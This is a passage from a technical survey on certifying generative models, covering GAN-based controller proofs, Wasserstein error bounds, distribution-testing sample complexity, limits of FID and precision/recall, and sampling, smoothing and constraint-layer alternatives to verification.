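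#### How well does the GAN cover the camera's images?

Katz and colleagues recognised that the guarantee is limited by the GAN's coverage, so they measured that coverage. For each of the 10,000 training images, they used a verifier to find the closest image that the GAN can generate. Their recall metric is the share of training images whose closest match is within a chosen distance. A distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from black to white, although the difference is usually spread over the whole image.

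The metric distinguished a good generator from a bad one. Most verifiers at the time needed a simpler network than the original convolutional GAN, so Katz and colleagues trained two smaller replacements. The first learned to copy the original generator's images. The second was trained against the discriminator and suffered mode collapse, drawing only the stretches of runway between dashes. The second had clearly worse recall, and they used the first for the proof.

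They also noticed that the generator produced strange artefacts when a latent variable was close to −1 or 1, the ends of its range. They restricted both variables to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the images the GAN would draw at random. Recall hardly changed, which suggests that the excluded images weren't needed to match the training set. But the recall metric uses only the GAN's training images, which all came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200-metre stretch of runway, so it does not measure the distance to images from a real camera.

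#### Later work with the same GAN

This proof assumes that the controller corrects the steering once a second. Faster corrections normally improve control, but they shrink the region that such methods can prove safe, because every step adds some approximation error. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) verifies a version that corrects continuously. It replaces the GAN and controller with a linear formula plus a margin of error in each small region of positions and headings, then uses a tool for differential equations to compute where the aircraft could go.

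This removed one unrealistic assumption but kept the GAN. The controller still received 8 × 16 pixel greyscale images, which Katz and colleagues had reduced from 200 × 360 pixel colour images.

The method is sound only if the true steering output always stays within the margin, and a contest benchmark checks this. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools solved all 60 problems in 2026, answering "proved" for 59 and giving a counterexample for the other. One of the nine, SobolBox, answers "proved" without producing an actual proof. Solving the benchmark establishes that the linear formulas are accurate enough, which is one step in proving that the aircraft stays on the runway.

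### Leaving the decoder out of the proof

In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that if a decoder can't generate some variation, such as different glasses, the verifier may wrongly report that glasses never affect the classifier. They also note that the encoder may map images to the wrong part of latent space, and that a good decoder makes verification slow.

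Their solution is to split the classifier in two. The early layers turn an image into a list of features, and the later layers turn the features into a label. They add an invertible layer that maps the features to latent values, and train it together with a decoder so that nearby latent values produce similar images. To verify a change, they take a set of latent values, invert the added layer to get a set of features, and pass that set through the later layers only. They use the decoder in verification only to display counterexamples.

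One test used 100 line segments in latent space, each joining the codes of a face and its mirror image, and a classifier that labels faces as male or female.

| Networks in the proof | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and whole classifier | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Large decoder and whole classifier | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Inverted layer and last part of classifier | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |

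The new method also worked on larger classifiers, including ResNet-18, where it proved at least 92 of 100 segments in each test. However, the rows of the table don't describe the same property. The small decoder led to 39 counterexamples and the inverted layer to only one. Some of the 39 may be due to blurred images that no camera would take, but the inverted layer may also leave out changes that would fool the classifier. Nothing guarantees that a straight line in the new latent space corresponds to a real turn of the head, and the classifier's own early layers help define that space.

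Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that their method doesn't solve this problem, and they propose ways to measure it, such as encoding images of intermediate poses and measuring how far the codes are from the line between the two extremes. Their counterexamples give another indication. Only 34% of those for faces still fooled the whole classifier once decoded, although a short search nearby found a real counterexample in every case. With 32 latent values all varying at once, the method proved fewer than 10% of cases, even when each value could change by only 0.01.

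### Does the proof carry over to the real system?

To conclude from the GAN-based proof that a real aircraft will stay on the runway, one needs three premises:

1. On every image the GAN can draw for a given cell, the controller's steering angle stays within the computed range.
2. At every position and heading, the real camera's image is one that the GAN can draw for the same position and heading.
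3. The aircraft moves as the equations predict, at a constant speed and without skidding.

The verifier proves the claim about steering angles, apart from possible rounding errors. Engineers can test the equations of motion by ordinary means. The claim about the camera's images is the weakest, and taken literally it is false. For a given position and heading, only two latent variables can change, so a real 128-pixel image will almost never match a generated one exactly.

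A weaker claim may be true: every real image is within some distance d of an image the GAN can generate for the same position and heading. The proof then needs an extra step, because the controller might react differently to two similar images. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the steering angle as a function of the image, the angles for the real and generated images differ by at most L·d. One could widen every steering range by that amount at both ends and repeat the analysis. If L were 2° per unit of distance and d were 1, each end would move by 2°, and fewer cells would probably be safe. Katz and colleagues left combining the GAN with this kind of image noise to future work.

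New photographs can support a statistical claim that d is large enough, though no finite set can prove it for every real image. Suppose engineers photograph the runway from the real aircraft 3,000 times at random, record the position and heading each time, and find a generated image within d of every photograph. They could then say with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of photographs taken this way have a generated image within d. A gradient search is enough for this test because it only has to find one such image for each photograph.

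Over 16 seconds with one image per second, the probability that at least one image has no match would be at most 1.6%, if the images at each step follow the same distribution as the test photographs. The guarantee would become a chance constraint with statistical confidence. It would also apply only to conditions like those in the photographs, so a test on dry afternoons would not cover rain or long shadows. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

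If a generator draws images that could never occur, the verifier may report a false alarm, which a person can recognise by inspecting the counterexample, as Wu and colleagues recommend. But if the generator leaves out images that do occur, the proof becomes easier and the verifier raises no alarm about the missing images. The collapsed runway generator, for example, left out the dashes, so the proof would have covered fewer images on which the controller could fail.

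A certificate for the generator could remove part of this uncertainty. For example, it could show that the runway images depict the requested position and heading, much as the contest's conditional GAN benchmark checks the distance to a vehicle. This would require a reliable way to judge position and heading from an image. But whether the generator leaves out real images depends on which images occur in the world, as well as on the network's weights.

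## Can a generator be certified to match the data distribution?

Certifying that a generator matches its data requires describing the distribution it generates and comparing that distribution with real data. The description is a purely mathematical problem because we know the network's weights and the distribution of its latent variable exactly, and researchers can solve it with proof for small networks. The comparison relies on samples, so it can give statistical confidence at best. Without strong assumptions about the data, even that can require more examples than anyone could collect.

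### Two distances between distributions

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Each way of moving it has a total, found by multiplying each portion of probability by the distance it moves and adding the results. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total.

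Suppose that real images have one pixel, which is black (0) half the time and white (1) the other half.

| Generated distribution | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Black 60% of the time, white 40% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Brightness 0.01 half the time, 0.99 half the time | 1 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the optimal transport plan moves 10% of the probability from black to white, a distance of 1. In the second, it moves all the probability, but only by 0.01. The total variation distance is still at its maximum in the second row because the two distributions have no outcome in common. Most GANs have the same problem, so the Wasserstein distance suits them better.

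A common variant, the 2-Wasserstein distance or W₂, averages the squared distances and takes the square root of the result. At most (W₂/r)² of the probability moves further than r, so a bound on W₂ can prove a chance constraint. For example, suppose a simple approximation of a generator's output distribution has a proved W₂ error of 0.05, and nothing in the approximation lies within 0.5 of a bad output. The generator then produces bad outputs at most 1% of the time.

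### Approximating the generated distribution

*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) approximates the output distribution of a function f by a finite list of outputs. The method divides the input space into cells, chooses a point cₖ in each, gives that point the probability of its whole cell, and applies f to every point. For a generator, the inputs would be the latent values z.

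To bound the error, they find two numbers for each cell, αₖ and βₖ, such that

‖f(z) − f(cₖ)‖² ≤ αₖ‖z − cₖ‖² + βₖ for every z in the cell.

Bound propagation supplies these numbers. Moving every output f(z) to f(cₖ) is one possible plan, and the cheapest plan can't cost more, so

W₂² ≤ sum over cells of (αₖDₖ + πₖβₖ).

Here πₖ is the probability of the cell, and Dₖ is the cell's contribution to the average squared distance between z and its nearest chosen point.

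An example is f(z) = max(0, z) with a standard Gaussian z, two cells that meet at zero, and the points −0.8 and 0.8. In the negative cell the output is always 0, so there is no error. In the positive cell, α = 1, β = 0 and D ≈ 0.18, so W₂ is at most √D ≈ 0.43. The bound is exact here. If we used the global Lipschitz constant of 1 in both cells, the negative cell would add another 0.18 under the square root and the bound would be 0.60.

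Using more points can make the error arbitrarily small, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The table shows the bounds that Figueiredo and colleagues proved for a simple test function that varies somewhat with the number of inputs.

| Inputs | 10 points | 100 points | 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.028 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.194 | 0.072 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.198 | 0.082 | 0.041 |
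| 4 | 0.804 | 0.408 | 0.211 |

Their largest test was a single neural network layer with ten inputs. The software package *discretize_distributions* (2025) automatically chooses the points for mixtures of Gaussians and reports a proved error. For a two-dimensional mixture, the error fell from 0.467 with 10 points to 0.020 with 10,000, and each run took less than a second. The package's benchmarks have only one or two dimensions.

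A generator with 100 Gaussian latent variables is far outside this range. One point at the centre approximates the latent distribution with a W₂ error of 10. Splitting ten of the coordinates in half gives 1,024 points and an error of 9.7. A classical result from information theory shows that no arrangement of 1,024 points can have an error below 9.3, and that an error of 1 would take at least 10¹⁰⁰ points. The output distribution could still be easy to approximate if it depended little on most of the latent variables, but a useful generator probably depends on many of them.

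#### Errors grow with depth

*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) approximates a network's output distribution layer by layer. At each layer, the method replaces the current distribution with a finite list of points and passes them through the nonlinear function. Multiplying by the next layer's random Gaussian weights turns the points into a mixture of Gaussians. These networks have random weights and a fixed input, the reverse of a generator, but the errors accumulate in a similar way.

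The table compares the proved bounds with sample-based estimates of the actual error. Both are W₂ distances divided by the typical size of the output, so replacing the distribution with a single point at zero would give an error of about 1.

| Network | Estimated error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 1 hidden layer | 0.0006 | 0.053 |
| Handwritten digits, 2 hidden layers | 0.0013 | 0.449 |
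| Clothing images, 2 hidden layers | 0.028 | 1.45 |
| Small photographs, convolutional with dropout | 0.27 | 180 |

The approximations are much more accurate than the proven bounds suggest. The proof multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants together, which again makes the bound far too large. Adams and colleagues proved that the bound goes to zero as the approximation becomes finer, but it can fall slowly. When they kept up to 10,000 components at each layer instead of 10, the bound for the last network fell only from 180 to 145.

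The same problem affects a function applied many times, as in a diffusion sampler. After the first step, the input distribution is only approximately known. Figueiredo and colleagues handle this by covering every input distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of a known one. They tested the method on a standard control problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley. After 50 steps, a bound based only on the Lipschitz constant reached 10¹⁴. Their method's bound levelled off near 3 because the car's position and speed have fixed limits. The estimated error was 0.07.

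### How many examples does a comparison need?

Even an exact description of the generated distribution would not show whether it matches the data. Suppose a generator produces N patterns with equal probability, and we want to know whether real data do the same or contain only half of the patterns, chosen at random. In the second case, the total variation distance between the two distributions would be ½.

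We can't tell from the examples which case we are in until some pattern appears twice, because until then both cases give a list of different patterns. Among m examples there are about m²/(2N) matching pairs in the first case and m²/N in the second. With 10,000 patterns and 1,000 examples, that is about 50 matches in the first case and 100 in the second, a difference that is easy to detect. With far fewer than √N examples, there are usually no matches.

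Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016) proved in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* that counting matching pairs can detect a total variation distance of ε with on the order of √N/ε² examples. Earlier work had shown that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

An output of 100 bits has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰, so the test needs about 10¹⁵ examples. Collecting them at a million per second would take 36 years. A 64 × 64 colour image is much larger, at 98,304 bits. Real images are far from uniformly random bits, and distributions concentrated on few patterns are easier to test, but a method that has to work for every distribution is still subject to this limit.

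#### Assumptions that reduce the number

Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2016), in *Testing Bayesian Networks*, study data in which each of n bits depends directly on at most d earlier bits, with d small. A Bayesian network is a diagram of these dependencies. If we know which bits each one depends on, and no conditional probability is too close to 0 or 1, the number of examples needed is on the order of 2^(d/2)·√n/ε².

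For 100 bits, d = 3 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2,800 examples, apart from a constant factor. If each bit depends on at most one other but we don't know which, the test needs on the order of n/ε² examples, or about 10,000. With no limit on d, a Bayesian network can represent any distribution, and the number of examples needed again grows exponentially with the number of bits.

Another assumption is monotonicity, which means that changing a bit from 0 to 1 never makes a pattern less likely. Canonne and colleagues report that assuming monotonicity makes it feasible to test whether data are uniform, but not whether they match an arbitrary given distribution. For photographs, nobody knows a short list of direct dependencies between pixels, and monotonicity is clearly false. A certificate based on either assumption would be only as reliable as the assumption.

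Comparing a fixed list of properties, such as the shares of named groups, is far easier. About 740 random photographs are enough to estimate the share of vans among real vehicles to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. About 2,100 are enough for 1,000 properties at once, as long as people choose the properties before looking at the photographs. A verifier could then bound the corresponding shares for the generator, which would give a statistical guarantee about the listed properties only.

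### What discriminators fail to detect

GAN training replaces a fixed list of checks with a discriminator, which can learn many different ones. A discriminator of limited size can learn only a limited range of checks, so a moderate number of examples is enough to estimate how well any discriminator of that size could tell generated examples from real ones. Because of the same limit, a poor generator can pass all of those checks.

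*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) describes an earlier theorem by Arora and others that if the discriminator has size n, a generator can come within ε of the best possible training score while producing only about n·log(n)/ε² different images. The reason is similar to the one for the list of properties. Every discriminator of that size gives a random set of that many real images nearly the same average score as the full distribution, so a generator that produces only those images passes, even if the real distribution contains vastly more.

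#### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang tested whether this happens in practice using the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possibilities. They generated a batch of images, used a program to select the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. If batches of s images often contain a near-duplicate pair, the generator probably produces only about s² distinguishable images.

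DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, was trained on about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Batches of 400 faces it generated contained a duplicate at least half the time. Squaring the batch size gives an estimate of about 160,000 different faces, fewer than in the training set. For a GAN variant that also trains an encoder, duplicates were this frequent in batches of 1,000, which suggests about a million different faces. For a GAN that generated CIFAR-10 images by class, duplicates were this frequent in batches of 50 for cars and frogs, and 500 for aeroplanes and ships.

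The duplicates did not closely resemble any training image, so these generators had not simply memorised their data. In a further rough test, the estimated variety grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator until it levelled off, as the theorem suggests.

*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018), a review, notes that the birthday test can detect mode collapse but can't prove that a generator has enough variety, or the right kind. The estimate of s² can also be misleading. If a generator produced one image 10% of the time and never repeated any other, a batch of 20 would probably contain a duplicate, even though the generator could produce an enormous number of different images. Arora and Zhang reply that repeating an image so often would be a failure in itself. They could not apply the test reliably to VAEs because the generated faces were too blurry to compare.

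#### Generators that fool every efficient discriminator

In *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) give strong evidence that a much larger discriminator would not solve the problem. They assume that local pseudorandom generators exist. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random bit string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from truly random bits. It is local if each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. In the example they tested, each output bit depends on five input bits, so a tiny ReLU network can compute it.

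Suppose such a function turns 100 random bits into 200. It can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so its output is far from uniform in total variation. More than 98% of all 200-bit strings differ from every possible output in more than 20 places, so the output is also far from uniform in Wasserstein distance. Even so, no efficient discriminator can reliably distinguish it from uniform.

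Chen and colleagues extend this idea to Gaussian latent variables and a wide family of continuous target distributions. For each target, they show that some ReLU generator with a fixed number of layers produces a distribution that stays a constant Wasserstein distance from the target. Any discriminator whose size, depth and Lipschitz constant grow only polynomially can tell the two distributions apart almost no better than by guessing. More training data would not help, because the result already assumes that the discriminator's average scores are known perfectly. An exponentially large discriminator could detect the difference, but it would be too large to train.

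The theorem shows that such generators exist but doesn't show that GAN training finds them. It also concerns discriminators that have access only to outputs, whereas a verifier can read the weights. In the example above, a verifier could immediately determine that 100 input bits allow at most 2¹⁰⁰ outputs. But reading the generator's weights provides no more information about the real data.

It is also hard to prove that a generator fools discriminators. Chen and colleagues show that an unconditional proof would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity, even for a fairly modest generator and shallow discriminators only slightly larger than its output. Known methods therefore cannot prove even the weaker claim that no discriminator of this size can distinguish such a generator's output from the real data.

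### Guarantees about training

Other theorems show that generative models can learn a distribution. Most of them are about a training procedure and show that, with enough data and suitable settings, it will probably produce a model with small error. A certificate would instead give a number for the error of one particular trained network.

#### PAC-Bayesian bounds

PAC-Bayesian bounds are the closest to certificates. They limit a model's error on new data using quantities measured on the training data. They hold with a chosen confidence for all candidate models at once, including the one that training selects. Mbacke, Clerc and Germain derived such bounds for VAEs and GANs in 2023. One of their VAE bounds limits the Wasserstein distance between real and generated images, and it depends on the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder.

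A VAE bound might add two distances between distributions. The distance from the real images to their reconstructions is at most the average reconstruction error. The distance from the reconstructions to newly generated images is at most the decoder's Lipschitz constant times the distance between the distribution of codes and the prior.

The second step can make the bound useless. The W₂ distance between one image's Gaussian and the prior is √(Σ(μ² + (σ − 1)²)), summed over the latent coordinates. Suppose that 20 coordinates have σ = 0.1, and that the codes of all the images together match the prior perfectly. If we compare each image's Gaussian with the prior separately, the distance is about 6. With a Lipschitz constant of 5, the bound on the generated images is at least 30. Two 28 × 28 greyscale images cannot be more than 28 apart, so this bound does not rule out any pair of images. A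 better bound would compare all the codes together with the prior, but their distribution depends on the unknown data.

Mbacke, Clerc and Germain obtained informative bounds for GANs on synthetic datasets. These bounds describe the average behaviour of a generator whose weights are partly random, and do not guarantee the behaviour of one fixed generator.

#### Flow matching

Flow matching trains the flow models mentioned earlier by having a network learn the velocity, at each point and time, that carries random noise towards an image. Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 bound the Wasserstein distance between the resulting distribution and the data distribution.

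Kunkel (2025), in *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees*, explains why small errors in the velocity can have large effects. If the correct velocity at x is λx and the network adds a constant error of 0.01, then by time 1 the generated distribution has shifted by 0.01·(e^λ − 1)/λ, which is 0.017 for λ = 1 and 0.29 for λ = 5. In general, the standard bound on the error in the generated distribution grows exponentially with the Lipschitz constant of the velocity. Kunkel identifies conditions on the data and the noise schedule that limit this constant, and proves a rate at which the error falls as the number of examples grows.

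*Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett, 2026) avoids this condition by analysing a sampler that adds fresh noise as it runs. Its main result is that the error depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways real images vary. With n examples, the error falls at a rate of about n^(−1/d) for any d above the intrinsic dimension. An earlier result had a rate of n^(−1/(D+5)), where D is the number of pixel values.

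For 64 × 64 colour images, D is 12,288, and the factor n^(−1/(D+5)) is still 0.999 with a million examples. If d is 20, the newer factor is 0.50 with a million examples but only falls to 0.25 with a trillion.

Each factor comes with an unspecified constant, so neither bounds any particular model's error. The intrinsic dimension of real photographs is also unknown. The theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues assumes that training finds the network with the lowest possible training loss, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

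*A Theory on Flow Matching with Neural Networks* (He, Yin and colleagues, 2026) removes that assumption by analysing gradient descent itself, but it covers only a two-layer network, whose width can be much larger than the number of training examples. In the paper's experiments, each starting point is a training example with noise added, whereas standard flow matching starts from noise independent of the data.

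#### When a training loss bounds the error

In some models, a small training loss certifies the finished network. *Universality and Convergence of Generative Flows* (Brunswic, 2026) studies GFlowNets, which learn to sample from a target distribution, often given by a formula. A GFlowNet moves through a series of states until it stops, and assigns an amount of "flow" to each move. If the flow into every state equals the flow out, the sampler matches the target exactly.

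Brunswic proves that losses based on the difference between inflow and outflow bound the total variation error, with explicit constants. Some losses based on their ratio can't provide such a bound. Suppose that 2 units of flow enter a state and 1 unit leaves. The difference is 1 and the ratio is 2. If another 1,000 units circulate through the state in a loop, the difference is still 1, but the ratio falls to 1.001. A loss based on the ratio would then be close to zero, even though the sampler's outputs had not changed.

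The theorems have computer-checked proofs. They could certify a particular trained sampler if someone computed its loss over every state, which is possible when there are few enough states to list. A target distribution given by a formula also doesn't have to be estimated from examples, unlike the target for VAEs and GANs trained on photographs.

### Why FID, precision and recall are not certificates

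The most common of the scores that developers compute from samples is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A program passes real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records a list of features for each image. It then computes the mean and covariance of the features in each set. FID is the squared W₂ distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. For a single feature with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, it is

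(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

FID can be zero for two very different distributions because it compares only their means and covariances. Suppose that a feature is −1 for half of the real images and 1 for the other half, but follows a standard Gaussian for generated images. Both distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the FID is 0. But the generator mostly produces values between −1 and 1, which never occur in real images. The true W₂ distance is 0.64, and the total variation distance is 1.

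With exact means and covariances, the square root of FID is never larger than the true W₂ distance between the features. A high FID would therefore prove a mismatch, but FID can't prove a match even when it is low. Reported scores are estimated from a limited number of images, usually without a proven margin of error. Differences that Inception's features don't record have no effect on the score.

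Precision and recall measure quality and variety separately. A common method draws a ball around each real image in feature space, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. An unusual real image can have a very large ball, and many poor generated images inside it would count towards precision. The results also depend on k and on the number of images.

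A generator that stored the real images used for scoring and returned each equally often would get a perfect result on all three measures, even though it could not produce any new images.

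## Can sampling or built-in constraints replace verification?

Sampling or built-in constraints can often replace verification. Running a generator many times and counting the failures is enough for someone who only needs to know that it rarely fails. If every output must obey a simple rule, a final layer can enforce it. Neither method requires analyzing the trained weights, so both work on generators far too large for current verifiers, though their guarantees differ from those of a certificate.

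| Method | Guarantee | Who benefits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The failure rate is below a limit, with a chosen confidence | Users who receive random outputs | Many runs for each request tested |
| Smoothing | Small changes to an input change the output only slightly, with a chosen confidence | Users whose inputs an attacker might alter | Thousands of runs for each output |
| Constraint layers and rejection | Every output passes a formula or an automatic check | Everyone who uses the outputs | Less realistic outputs, or discarded ones |
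| Restrictions on training | The model is unlikely to reproduce any one training example | People whose data or work is in the training set, and users who might copy it unknowingly | Noise in training, or extra models |

### Counting failures

Suppose someone generates n random outputs for one request and finds no bad ones. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The rate at which that probability falls to 5% is

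p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. At any higher failure rate, at least one bad output would have appeared with probability above 95%. So 3,000 draws without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million draws, or 50 minutes for a generator that makes 1,000 images per second. A rate of one in a billion would take 35 days. Extra confidence is much cheaper, since 99.99% confidence takes only about three times as many draws as 95%.

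When some sampled outputs are bad, the usual way to bound the true failure rate is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If 3 of 1,000 outputs are bad, the 95% interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%. At the lower rate, 3 or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and at the upper rate, 3 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Intervals computed this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, however few outputs are sampled. The common bell-curve approximation would give −0.04% to 0.64% here, which includes impossible negative rates.

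The confidence level assumes a single test of one generator. A generator with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 draws. If a developer tests 14 such generators and reports only the ones that pass, the chance that at least one passes is about 50%.

*Lumos* (2025) applies the same idea to systems built on language models. A typical specification is that the system responds safely to at least 99% of prompts from a distribution designed to elicit harm. To test this, one draws independent prompts, counts the safe responses and computes a confidence interval. Earlier certifiers of this kind used the Clopper–Pearson method to compute it. If every response is safe, 299 prompts are enough for 95% confidence. The result covers only that distribution, and real users may write different prompts. A GAN avoids part of this problem because the developer's software draws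 z, so the test can use exactly the distribution that users will get.

#### One request or a whole range

The 3/n limit applies to one conditioning input. For 1,000 distances, separate tests at 95% confidence could give about 50 wrong limits. For all 1,000 limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each test needs 99.995% confidence. With a limit of 0.1%, that takes about 9,900 draws per distance, or 9.9 million in all.

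Even then, the guarantee covers only those 1,000 distances. If the generator always fails at 20.005 metres and the test uses 20.00 and 20.01, no number of draws at those two distances will reveal the failure. Drawing the distances at random as well bounds only the average failure rate, which is a weaker property, as the section on specifications showed. A proved Lipschitz constant could extend the guarantee to the distances between those tested, but proving one requires analysing the network.

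Sampling and verification can also be combined. Suppose someone draws 3,000 values of z and, for each, a verifier tries to prove that the output is good at every distance in the range. Only the distance varies in each proof, so the verifier has a single input to split. If all 3,000 proofs succeed, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of latent values fail at one or more distances in the range. The combination covers every distance in a continuous range, which sampling alone can't do, and avoids splitting a 100-dimensional latent space.

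#### When sampling is enough

Sampling is hard to improve on for estimating the failure rate on a single request, unless that rate is tiny. About 17,000 random runs give a 95% interval 1.5 percentage points wide for any network, however many inputs it has. That is as narrow as the best range Li and colleagues proved for networks with five inputs. Sampling also tests the program people will run, including its rounding errors. Mirman and colleagues outperformed sampling with guaranteed bounds, but only along line segments in latent space.

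A proof is better than sampling when the tolerable failure rate is extremely low or when z isn't random. If users can choose the random seed, someone who tries a million seeds has a 63% chance of finding a failure that occurs once in a million draws. Only a proof that covers every z in a region can rule out such failures, and only within that region.

### Smoothing the generator

Sampling can support a claim about every input near a given one if people replace the network with a smoothed version. For classifiers, the smoothed version adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common label. Images have no most common value, so Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, look for the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs and return its centre. A ball is all the images within some distance of a central one, and the distance can be almost any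 measure of similarity.

Let x be the input and r the largest alteration allowed. Suppose a ball of radius R around the smoothed output at x contains more than half of the noisy outputs at every altered input x′ within r. Then the smallest ball that contains half of the noisy outputs at x′, whose centre is the smoothed output at x′, has a radius of at most R. The two balls' shares of the outputs at x′ add up to more than 100%, so the balls must overlap, and the smoothed output moves by at most 2R.

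It remains to find R without testing every x′. If a share p of the noisy outputs at x falls in a ball, then at any x′ within r the share is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Keeping this above one half requires p to be more than 84% if r = σ, and more than 98% if r = 2σ. So one samples outputs at x and finds a radius that contains slightly more than the required share, with a margin for sampling error.

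Computing the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, so Kumar and Goldstein return the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others. This raises the bound from 2R to 3R, but the basic method then returns an image the network produced rather than a blurred average.

#### Results on a GAN and on autoencoders

Kumar and Goldstein smoothed BigGAN, a large GAN that turns 128 latent values into 128 × 128-pixel photographs. They measured the change in the image with LPIPS, which compares the features an image-recognition network computes from each image. LPIPS uses squared differences, which raises the bound again, to 10R. They certified 50 random latent vectors, with 99% confidence for each, against changes of length 0.01 to 0.05. The certified distance grew quickly with the size of the change, partly because of the factor of 10, but the smoothed images looked much like the originals.

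These changes are tiny compared with the distance between two random draws from a 128-dimensional standard Gaussian, which is typically about 16. A ball of radius 0.05 holds less than 10⁻²⁷⁴ of the probability, so certifying latent vectors one at a time could never cover a useful share of what BigGAN generates.

They also smoothed autoencoders for MNIST and CIFAR-10 against image changes of length up to 1.0. To compare two reconstructions, they subtracted one from the other and added up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the result. This measure is zero if an attacker makes the reconstruction uniformly brighter, so the certificate would not limit such a change.

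Smoothing has the advantage of needing no access to the weights. In 2021 it gave guarantees for BigGAN, a large GAN that generates photographic images, using a similarity measure that agrees well with human judgement. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed generator, which ran the original 2,000 times for each image. Smoothing could replace a local robustness proof, but not a proof that the outputs are acceptable.

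### Building the rule into the generator

If a formula defines acceptable outputs, a final layer can enforce it. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) presents such a layer for generators of tabular data, such as synthetic medical records. The layer enforces linear inequalities, such as the rule that a patient's highest haemoglobin level must be at least as high as the lowest.

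The layer processes the values in a chosen order. For each value, it computes the range the rules allow, given the values already set, and moves the value to the nearest end if it lies outside. Suppose the rules are x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ > 5, and the generator produces x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 3. If the layer kept x₁ at 3, no value of x₂ could satisfy both rules. So it first combines the rules to eliminate x₂, which gives x₁ > 5, and then sets both values just above 5. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the order matters because repairing a violation of one rule can break another rule that shares columns with it.

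Stoian and colleagues proved that every output satisfies the rules if the rules are consistent. The proof depends only on the final layer, so it holds for any weights, even untrained ones. Without the layer, four of the five generators broke at least one rule in more than 95% of the medical records they produced. With it, no generator broke a rule on any dataset. In 29 of 30 cases, the layer added at most 0.03 seconds to the time taken to generate 1,000 outputs.

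Training the generators with the layer also made their data slightly more useful. Classifiers trained on the generated data and tested on real data scored higher for four of the five generators and practically the same for the fifth. Adding the layer to an already trained generator made little difference to these scores.

#### Rules with "or"

Linear inequalities define a convex set, but many rules do not, such as a rule that any house sold in postcode 98004 must cost more than $400,000. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) extended the layer to rules that combine inequalities with "and", "or" and "not". All five original generators broke the house-sale rules in every record, and the new layer removed all the violations. In the worst case, the number of combined rules grows too fast to compute.

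The maze from the planning experiments has a rule of this kind. When y is below 30, the vehicle's x must be at most 20 or at least 30. A layer that moves each position to the nearest allowed x would move 24 to 20 and 26 to 30. Two neighbouring points on a path would then be on opposite sides of the wall, so no vehicle could follow the path even though every position satisfies the rule.

#### The cost in realism

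Upreti and Belle (2026), in *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary*, found a similar problem in tabular data. In a taxi record, the drop-off must come after the pick-up. If the generator gets this wrong, the layer moves the drop-off to just after the pick-up, so the trip lasts almost no time. If half of the original outputs break the rule, half of the trips after correction have almost zero duration.

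They compared the real and generated distributions of such differences using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative probability curves, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. On four datasets, the distance for the constraint layer was between 0.57 and 1.00, even though every output obeyed the rules. The mismatch is worst when the difference is small compared with the values themselves. In one chemistry dataset, two energies of a molecule differ by about a hundred-thousandth of their own spread, and the layer gave nearly every molecule a difference of almost zero. Standard scores based on each column separately did not reveal this.

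Their solution is to have the generator produce the difference directly. It outputs a and a second number t, then computes

b = a + log(1 + eᵗ).

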